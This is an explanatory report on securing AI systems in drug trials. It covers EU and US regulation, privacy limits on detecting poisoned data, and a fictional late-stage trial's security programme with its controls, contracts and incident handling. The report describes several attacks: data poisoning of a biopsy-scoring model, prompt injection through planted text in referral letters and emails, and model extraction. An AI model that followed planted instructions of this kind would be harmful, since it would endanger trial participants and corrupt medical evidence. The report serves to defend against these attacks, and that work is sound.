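Article 15 of the AI Act is much more specific. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. One paragraph covers errors and inconsistencies, and the next requires resilience against outsiders who try to change a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers are legally required to take measures against data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. These are most of the attacks in the NIST catalogue.

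Two limits keep this from applying to much of drug development. The Act does not cover AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 15 also applies only to high-risk systems, and drug trials are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026) concludes that most uses of AI in the life of a medicine will not be subject to the high-risk requirements.

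A sponsor that built Drug A's model for one trial and used it nowhere else could claim the research exemption. That claim might be disputed because the model also determines how staff care for trial participants, which is close to what medical-device software does, and the Act as adopted in 2024 counts many AI medical devices as high-risk. If a vendor sold the same model to hospitals for ordinary care, the model would no longer meet the exemption's "sole purpose" condition. A separate exemption for testing AI before it goes on the market does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so the sponsor could not easily rely on that either.

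The high-risk duties, originally due to apply from August 2026, have also been delayed. The Digital Omnibus, the amending law that postponed them, took effect on 27 July, shortly before they were due to apply, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The last row of the table lists the new dates, taken from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

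| Document | Is it binding? | Whom it concerns | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance | No, and it would not be if finalised | Sponsors and others who use AI to support decisions about drugs | No date |
| EMA and FDA principles | No | Anyone who develops or uses AI for evidence about medicines | Published January 2026 |
| ICH E6(R3) | Partly in the EU, where the law requires good clinical practice and appropriate account of ICH guidelines; not in the US | Sponsors, investigators and firms working for them | 23 July 2025 in the EU; published by the FDA in September 2025 |
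| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, for high-risk systems outside the research exemption | Mainly the companies that provide the systems | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products |

American sponsors do have binding duties under older rules. Part 11, the FDA's regulation on electronic records, has required audit trails and limits on access since the 1990s. The EU's draft Annexes 11 and 22 would add requirements for manufacturing once they are final.

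### Privacy law and the search for poisoned data

Privacy law can hinder the record comparisons that expose poisoning, as Abtahi and colleagues argue, but an auditor rarely needs names. Coded records, termed *pseudonymised* in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), are enough for outlier screening and for checking whether one site's data distort the model.

The reply is convincing within a single trial. The sponsor already holds coded records from every site and must check their quality. The GDPR allows the use of health data to ensure high standards of quality and safety in medicines, and for research with suitable safeguards. It also requires organisations to protect the integrity of personal data and to test their security measures regularly, so it would be strange to read it as a ban on looking for tampering.

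Abtahi and colleagues have a stronger case when the records belong to several hospitals or rival companies. Coded data usually count as personal data for whoever holds the key, so each institution needs a legal basis, a contract and often an ethics committee's approval. EU countries can add conditions for health data. The EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot realistically identify anyone. This may make it easier to use an outside auditor, though the institution that sends the data must still follow the GDPR. A hospital can lawfully complete all these steps but may decide that a voluntary audit is not worth the trouble.

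Each hospital also assigns its own patient codes, so the codes can't be used to match patients across hospitals. To check whether the same person appears in both datasets, two hospitals could each compute a hash of the patient's national identity number and compare the results. A plain hash is unsafe because a ten-digit number has only ten billion possible values, which a computer trying a billion a second would get through in ten seconds. The hospitals should add a secret key to the hash and have a third party without the key compare the results. This finds people who appear in both datasets but not invented patients, since their identity numbers can be invented too.

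The Digital Omnibus may have helped a little because, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain kinds of bias. A bias check compares a model's errors across groups of patients, and the same comparison could reveal data poisoning aimed at one group. But a cautious lawyer might object that legislators thought bias detection needed explicit permission and gave none for detecting poisoning. Sponsors can avoid part of this problem by mentioning later security audits in the consent document, where Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney already advise them to explain any AI use.

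Privacy law seems more likely to delay the detection of poisoning than to make it impossible. A company hinders its own investigation more than the GDPR does if it deletes site codes before training when the law would let it keep them under protection.

### Should attack tests be compulsory?

Accuracy on ordinary data does not guarantee accuracy under attack, so the simplest remedy would be to require *adversarial testing*, in which testers deliberately try to make the model fail. The AI Act already requires it for the most powerful general-purpose models. In the same month as its drug guidance, the FDA published draft guidance on AI in medical devices that names data poisoning and model evasion as threats to address. There seems little reason to ask developers about evasion when a model reads scans in a clinic but not when it reads them for a trial's endpoint, since the trial result may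 affect everyone who later takes the drug.

When testing is voluntary, sponsors also have a reason not to test, because they have to document and fix any weakness they find, which may delay the trial. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney say that investors now ask about AI and cybersecurity, which creates some outside pressure. But investors are mainly protecting the value of the drug, and trial participants have no way to ask for the test results.

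One argument against compulsory tests is that a pass covers only the attacks tried. If testers try one kind of attack 300 times without success, its true success rate is probably below 1%, but an attack they did not think of might still work. A vendor that knows the official tests can also train its model to pass them. Another argument is that adversarial training can reduce accuracy on normal data, as Gerhart and Iyangar reported for skin images. A rule that pushed every sponsor towards it could make trials less reliable in order to prevent an attack that nobody has yet publicly reported. Money spent on hashes and access control might prevent more harm.

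For some models the test is close to meaningless, and this objection should decide the form of any rule. A liver enzyme of 30 indicates a lower risk than one of 120, so Drug A's model is right to change its answer, and no training could enable it to detect that a particular 30 is false. Testers would "fool" any good model of this kind at the first attempt. The test makes more sense for biopsy images, because a change too small to see does not alter the scarring, so a different fibrosis stage is a mistake. Medical notes fall in between, since a planted instruction should not affect the model's answer but a planted diagnosis should.

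A sensible requirement would therefore depend on the type of input as well as the FDA's risk rating. For high-risk models that read images, free text or long series of sensor readings, testers would attack the model itself. If a high-risk model reads only a few numbers from a table, they would try to alter those numbers before they reach the model and check whether anyone notices. These tests would fit in step 4 of the draft guidance, and might also fit in the software supplement that Eglovitch describes.

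Neither document could make the tests compulsory, because FDA guidance is only a recommendation. The agency can decline to rely on evidence it finds unconvincing, which gives its recommendations some force, but only a regulation or a new law could require the tests. A US senator released draft legislation in October 2026 that would give the FDA new authority over AI, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

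## A security programme for one late-stage trial

This trial, its staff and its figures are fictional, but the guidance is real. A company is testing a drug for MASH in 900 patients at 150 sites, with half on placebo. Enrolment takes 18 months. Each patient has a biopsy at the start and another a year later, so the trial's last biopsy comes 30 months after its first. The endpoint is an improvement of at least one fibrosis stage.

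The trial uses four AI systems. A language model at the sites searches patient records for people who might qualify. A vendor's image model scores the biopsies, and a pathologist signs off each score. The CRO's model ranks the sites by risk so that its monitors know which to visit. The sponsor uses an AI assistant to draft documents.

### The inventory

The sponsor starts by listing the systems and naming an owner for each. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) treats such an inventory as the foundation for governance. The council is a US industry body whose members include hospitals and drug companies.

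| | Patient screening | Biopsy scoring | Site-risk monitoring | Document assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner at the sponsor | Head of recruitment | Head of pathology | Head of clinical operations | Head of regulatory writing |
| Model version | Fixed for the trial | Locked, with its hash on file | Retrained every quarter | Updated by its provider |
| Data it reads | Patient records | Scanned slides | Coded trial data from all sites | Protocol, safety tables, contractors' reports, e-mail |
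| What it may do | Suggest patients | Suggest scores | Rank sites | Search files and write drafts |
| Supplier | Software firm A, which rents a language model | Pathology company and its cloud host | The CRO | Software firm B, which rents the same language model |

The council also recommends recording the age of the training data, the versions of the software libraries, and every account or key that a system uses to log in elsewhere. If a system can act, the entry should state whether anyone can undo its actions.

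The screening tool and the document assistant depend on the same language model, so the sponsor could lose both if that model's provider had a breach. The CRO retrains its risk model on data from the sites, so a dishonest site could gradually train the model to treat that site's odd results as normal.

The first version of the list will also be incomplete. AI often arrives in an ordinary software update, with no purchase to review. Some of the 150 sites may already use AI to write up consultations, in which case the screening model will process those notes as if a doctor had written them.

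### Ranking the systems

| Rank | System | Harm if someone compromises it | Ease of reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biopsy scoring | Very high, because it could change the trial's result and so the treatment of everyone with the disease | Moderate, because the attacker needs access to the vendor's systems or the stored images |
| 2 | Patient screening | High, because the drug could injure someone who should not take it, although doctors examine patients before the first dose | Very easy, because many people can add text to a patient's record |
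| 3 | Document assistant | Moderate at first, but high once the trial has results to leak | Easy, because one e-mail may be enough |
| 4 | Site-risk monitoring | Moderate, because fraud or unreported side effects could continue for longer | Moderate, because each site controls only its own data |

The order of the first two is debatable. The scoring model comes first because an altered model affects every biopsy it reads, while a planted sentence usually affects one patient. But the council puts patient safety above everything else, which might favour the screening tool. If the drug has a narrow margin between a useful dose and a toxic one, the sponsor could reasonably reverse the order.

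The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) sorts systems into four levels of impact, from low to critical, without considering how easy they are to reach. Read literally, it might rate the biopsy model only medium, the second level, because a person reviews every output and keeps full control. That rating would be too low because, under a review rule like AIM-NASH's, a one-point error would usually go uncorrected, and one point decides the endpoint.

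The ranking also changes during the trial. The screening tool poses no further risk once enrolment ends and someone switches it off. The document assistant becomes more dangerous when the statisticians open the treatment list.

### What the published guidance offers

The Health Sector Coordinating Council announced its AI guidance series, including planned incident playbooks, in *Health Sector Publishes Previews for A.I. Cybersecurity Guidance* (2025). It published the supplier guide in April 2026 and the governance guide in May, and TechTarget's *New HSCC guidance confronts AI cyber risk, champions governance* reported that more would follow. These guides are strongest on organisational questions, such as who approves a system, what a contract should contain and who responds to an incident.

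The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) aims its machine learning principles more at the people who build and run models, and covers a model's life from design to disposal. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, has a top ten for applications built on language models, which ranks prompt injection first. That list suits the screening tool and the document assistant, but much of it does not apply to a network that labels pixels.

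MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (Rahi, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) counts 167 techniques in it, grouped by the attacker's goal. A sponsor can go through the catalogue for each system and check which techniques would work against it. The council's governance guide includes a form for this, with ATLAS codes for poisoning, evasion and model extraction already filled in. The form has no codes for prompt injection, so the sponsor has to look those up.

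All four bodies regard the supply chain and the training data as targets. They differ most on disclosure. The NCSC advises designers to minimise what an adversary can learn about a system, while the council wants suppliers of high-risk AI to provide a list of the model's components, data sources and known failures. A vendor can satisfy both by giving the list to the sponsor in confidence, provided the sponsor protects it as carefully as its own confidential information.

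The council wrote mainly for hospitals and the other three wrote for any industry, so the sponsor has to work out for itself how to protect the blinding.

### What ordinary monitoring would catch

Security teams already watch for stolen passwords, odd logins and large downloads, and Rahi and colleagues argue that much of this work also protects clinical AI. They collected 1,214 records of techniques used by 44 groups, malware families and campaigns that had targeted health care. The records run from 2017 to 2024, which is shorter than the "decade" in the paper's title. From the records they picked 42 techniques that defenders should learn to detect first, and they conclude that detecting those 42 does not require a separate AI programme.

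Much of the argument holds for this trial. Twelve of the 44 attackers used valid accounts, as FulcrumSec says it did at Novo Nordisk. An alert about a strange login to the image store is useful whether the intruder wants to steal patient data or change a score. In the five campaigns whose duration the researchers could measure, intruders stayed for an average of 517 days, more than half the length of this trial. Five is a small sample, though, and the durations ranged from 61 to 731 days.

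The link to AI is less well supported. MITRE has published only 33 links between ATLAS and ATT&CK, its catalogue of conventional attacks, and the researchers inferred the rest. Only six of the 23 top-priority techniques in their table have a link published by MITRE.

They also leave model integrity and the security of data pipelines to other controls, and those exceptions cover much of what could go wrong in this trial. Ordinary monitoring would probably miss all of the following:

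- a referral letter with planted text, which a clerk uploads in the normal way
- invented patients, entered by a coordinator with a valid login
- a scoring model that the vendor trained on poisoned slides before the trial began
- a paying customer of the vendor who sends in thousands of images to build an imitation of the model

None of these requires breaking into a computer that the sponsor monitors. Neither does the researchers' own example, in which a hospital downloads a tampered model file.

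A sponsor with a limited budget should still begin with accounts and logs, which protect all four systems and the treatment list. Hashes and reference images for the scoring model should come next, because they cost little and ordinary logs cannot replace them. Adversarial testing can follow, starting with the highest-ranked systems.

### Controls from the first patient to the archive

| When | Control | Who is responsible | Evidence kept |
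|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first patient | Record the scoring model's hash and seal a copy outside the vendor's systems | Head of pathology | Signed hash, receipt for the copy |
| | Give the treatment list and the images different administrators | Head of security | Lists of who has access |
| | Test the screening tool with planted text | Head of recruitment | Test letters and the tool's answers |
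| During enrolment and treatment | Run 200 reference images through the scoring model every week | Head of pathology | Dated scores |
| | Review a random sample of patients the screening tool rejected | Site investigators | Their own judgements, made before they see the tool's |
| | Visit ten sites at random each quarter, whatever their risk ranking | Head of clinical operations, through the CRO | Random selection and visit reports |
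| At database lock | Score all 1,800 images again with the sealed copy before anyone opens the treatment list | Head of pathology | List of matches and differences |
| | Cut the document assistant off from outside mail and the web | Head of regulatory writing | Record of the settings |
| After the trial | Close all accounts and collect proof of deletion | Head of security | Certificates from suppliers |
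| | Archive the model, instructions and logs | Head of clinical operations | Index with hashes |

The random visits are there in case a site has fooled the risk model. Over ten quarters, the chance that the CRO visits any particular site at least once is

1 − (140/150)¹⁰ ≈ 50%

Twenty random visits a quarter would raise this to about 76%. Neither figure is high enough to rely on alone, but a site that wants to cheat cannot rule out a random visit by looking ordinary to the model.

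The sponsor also has to decide in advance who can stop a system without calling a meeting. In this trial, the head of pathology can suspend scoring at any hour. The council's governance guide recommends rehearsing an AI incident with the suppliers at least once a year. The sponsor should hold one rehearsal before the first patient enrols, so that problems such as a missing telephone number can be fixed before they cause harm.

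### Supplier contracts

Outside companies supply all four systems, so the sponsor can inspect or stop the systems only as far as its contracts allow. The council's supplier guide contains sample clauses that a sponsor can adapt.

The sample clause on changes requires the vendor to send detailed notes 30 days before an update and install it in a test environment first. The customer may delay or reject the update, and the vendor must help restore the old version if the new one causes trouble. The scoring model needs a stricter rule that bars any change before the last biopsy unless the sponsor agrees in writing. The vendor's servers will still need security updates, and the guide suggests 72 hours' notice for these. After each one, the sponsor should rerun the reference images and check the security settings, because updates sometimes reset them.

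The council's two guides differ on how quickly a vendor should report an incident. The supplier guide's sample clause allows two hours for critical incidents and 24 hours for others, while the governance guide sets an outer limit of 72 hours for a compromised model where the law or the contract requires notice. In this trial's busiest months, the vendor scores three or four biopsies a day, so a 72-hour delay could mean about ten more scores from a suspect model. The sponsor should ask for two hours, starting when the vendor suspects a problem, because proof may take weeks.

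The sample audit clause gives the vendor 30 days' notice. That is reasonable for a routine inspection but too long after suspected tampering, because logs may have expired by then. The contract should also give the sponsor's investigators immediate access in an emergency.

Deletion is harder to get right. The guide calls for the vendor to return the customer's data within 30 days of the contract's end, destroy its own copies and certify their destruction. For patient data, the deletion requirement extends to anything left in a model's weights. The governance guide notes that removing one patient's influence from a trained model may be impossible, and a vendor is unlikely to destroy a model that serves other customers. It is simpler to forbid the vendor from training on the trial's data, which the sample clauses also do.

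Deletion can also destroy evidence. The governance guide recommends keeping every model version that was in use, so that investigators can reconstruct what it did. EU law requires sponsors to keep a trial's master file for at least 25 years. The contract should therefore exempt the sealed copy of the scoring model from deletion. An independent company can hold that copy with the matching code and release it only for an inspection or an incident.

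The guide suggests at least 12 to 18 months' warning before a vendor retires a product, but this trial lasts 30 months, so the vendor should promise in its contract to support the model until the last biopsy has a final score. The sponsor has no contract with the vendor's cloud host or with the company that rents out the language model, so each supplier's contract must require it to impose the same duties on its own suppliers.

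### Attacking the models on purpose

The council recommends adversarial testing for high-risk systems before they go into use, after any major update and at least once a year. An organisation with few specialists can rely on an independent report from the vendor and test only its own connections to the product.

For the scoring model, testers would alter images slightly and check whether the fibrosis stage changes. If the vendor refuses to hand over the weights for this test, the testers can work on the vendor's premises. For the screening tool, they would plant instructions and false facts in invented records. For the document assistant, they would send e-mails like the one in EchoLeak. The risk model reads tables of numbers, and testing it takes statistical skill that many trial teams lack.

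AI agents may be able to do some of that work. In July 2026, *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* described an experiment in which each agent received a trained clinical model, a patient dataset and written instructions for four tests. The agent had to write the code itself, within 40 turns and inside a closed container. One test altered the inputs with the fast gradient sign method, and another attempted membership inference. The third checked calibration, for example whether about 70% of patients with a predicted risk of 70% had the outcome. The fourth counted how many small steps it took to alter a patient's record enough to change the model's prediction. The agent then combined the results into a single security score.

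| Agent's model | Successful audits | Cost of 18 audits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | $8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | $12 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | $27 |

The two better models cost less than a dollar per audit, so the CRO could repeat the tests every time it retrains its risk model. Even with 18 successes out of 18, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 15%. One way GPT-4o failed was by making an arithmetic mistake when it combined the results, so a person or a simple program should recalculate the final score.

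An audit counted as successful if the agent matched a known answer. The experiment therefore shows that agents can carry out a written test plan, but gives little evidence about whether they would find a weakness the plan omits. The clinical models predicted breast cancer and deaths in intensive care from tables, so the results may not carry over to biopsy images. The weights in the security score come from an earlier paper by the same author, and nobody has independently validated them. The sponsor would do better to look at the four results separately, because a well-calibrated model can raise its total score while remaining easy to attack.

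### A suspect scoring model

In month 20, the head of pathology adds 40 reference images of livers with little fat, because the original set contained few of them. The sealed copy of the model and the vendor's working copy should give identical scores, but their scores differ on five of the new images. Each time, the working copy's score is one fibrosis stage too low. The scores for all 200 older images still match.

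The head of pathology suspends scoring within the hour. Sites keep taking and scanning biopsies, and the images stay in storage. Enrolment has closed, so no patient needs a score urgently. The vendor offers to reinstall the model immediately, which would restore the service but destroy the best evidence. The council's governance guide recommends saving the weights, settings and logs before any repair, and cancelling credentials that an intruder may have used.

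Investigators copy everything, compute hashes of the copies and give one set to an outside company. They compare the working model's hash with the one on file, and the two differ. If they had matched, the cause would probably be in the surrounding software, where an innocent library update can also change a score. An intruder may have replaced the model file, or an engineer may have installed the wrong version. The investigators need to find out which, but the trial can't use the affected scores either way.

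Next, a team with no access to the treatment list rescores all the stored images. It installs the sealed copy on a clean computer and uses only images whose hashes match those recorded at the scanner. By month 20, the vendor has scored 900 first biopsies and about 400 second ones. The new scores differ from the old ones for 18 biopsies, all among the 70 second biopsies scored in the past six weeks. In each case, the working model had scored the biopsy one stage too low and the pathologists had accepted the score. The weekly tests had missed the problem because the older reference images did not resemble the livers that the altered model misjudged.

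The scores from the first biopsies are unaffected, so no one entered the trial because of a false score. If any of those scores had changed, doctors would immediately have had to check whether the patients concerned should still be taking the drug.

The list of changed scores could also break the blinding, because if the drug clears fat from the liver, most of the 18 patients are probably taking it. The sponsor's trial team should learn how many scores changed, but not whose. The names go to the independent data monitoring committee, outside experts who may see the treatment assignments while the trial is running. If all 18 patients were on the drug and were wrongly counted as responders, they would raise its response rate by 4 percentage points (18 of 450).

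The sponsor informs the ethics committee and the regulators before it has all the facts. In the EU, it has seven days to report a serious breach of the trial's rules, including one likely to make the data significantly less reliable. The first report covers what happened, whether any participant is in danger, what the sponsor has stopped and when it will report again. It leaves out anything that could reveal who is taking the drug. The ethics committee should already know about the model, since the council notes that AI used to assess endpoints may need ethical review before a study begins.

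The vendor can resume scoring only after it has found and fixed the cause. The council's supplier guide would also require a signed statement from the vendor's head of security, and an independent penetration test if an intruder may have reached the vendor's systems. The sponsor adds the 40 new images to the weekly set and asks whether any of its other systems share a component with the compromised one.

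The sponsor wrote the rules for deciding which data stand before the first patient enrolled, so nobody can choose them to suit the result.

| What the check finds | What the trial uses |
|---|---|
| The image is intact and both scores agree | The original score |
| The image is intact but the scores differ | The clean model's score, after a new pathologist's review |
| Someone has altered the image | A new scan of the glass slide, scored by the clean model and reviewed |
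| The image is altered and the slide is unusable | No score, with the gap handled as the statistical plan prescribes |

New pathologists review all 70 biopsies from the six weeks without knowing which 18 scores changed. The old scores remain in the database, marked as superseded. When the trial ends, the statisticians analyse the results twice, once with the corrected scores and once without the 70 patients. If the drug works in one analysis and fails in the other, the regulators will have to decide how far to rely on the trial.
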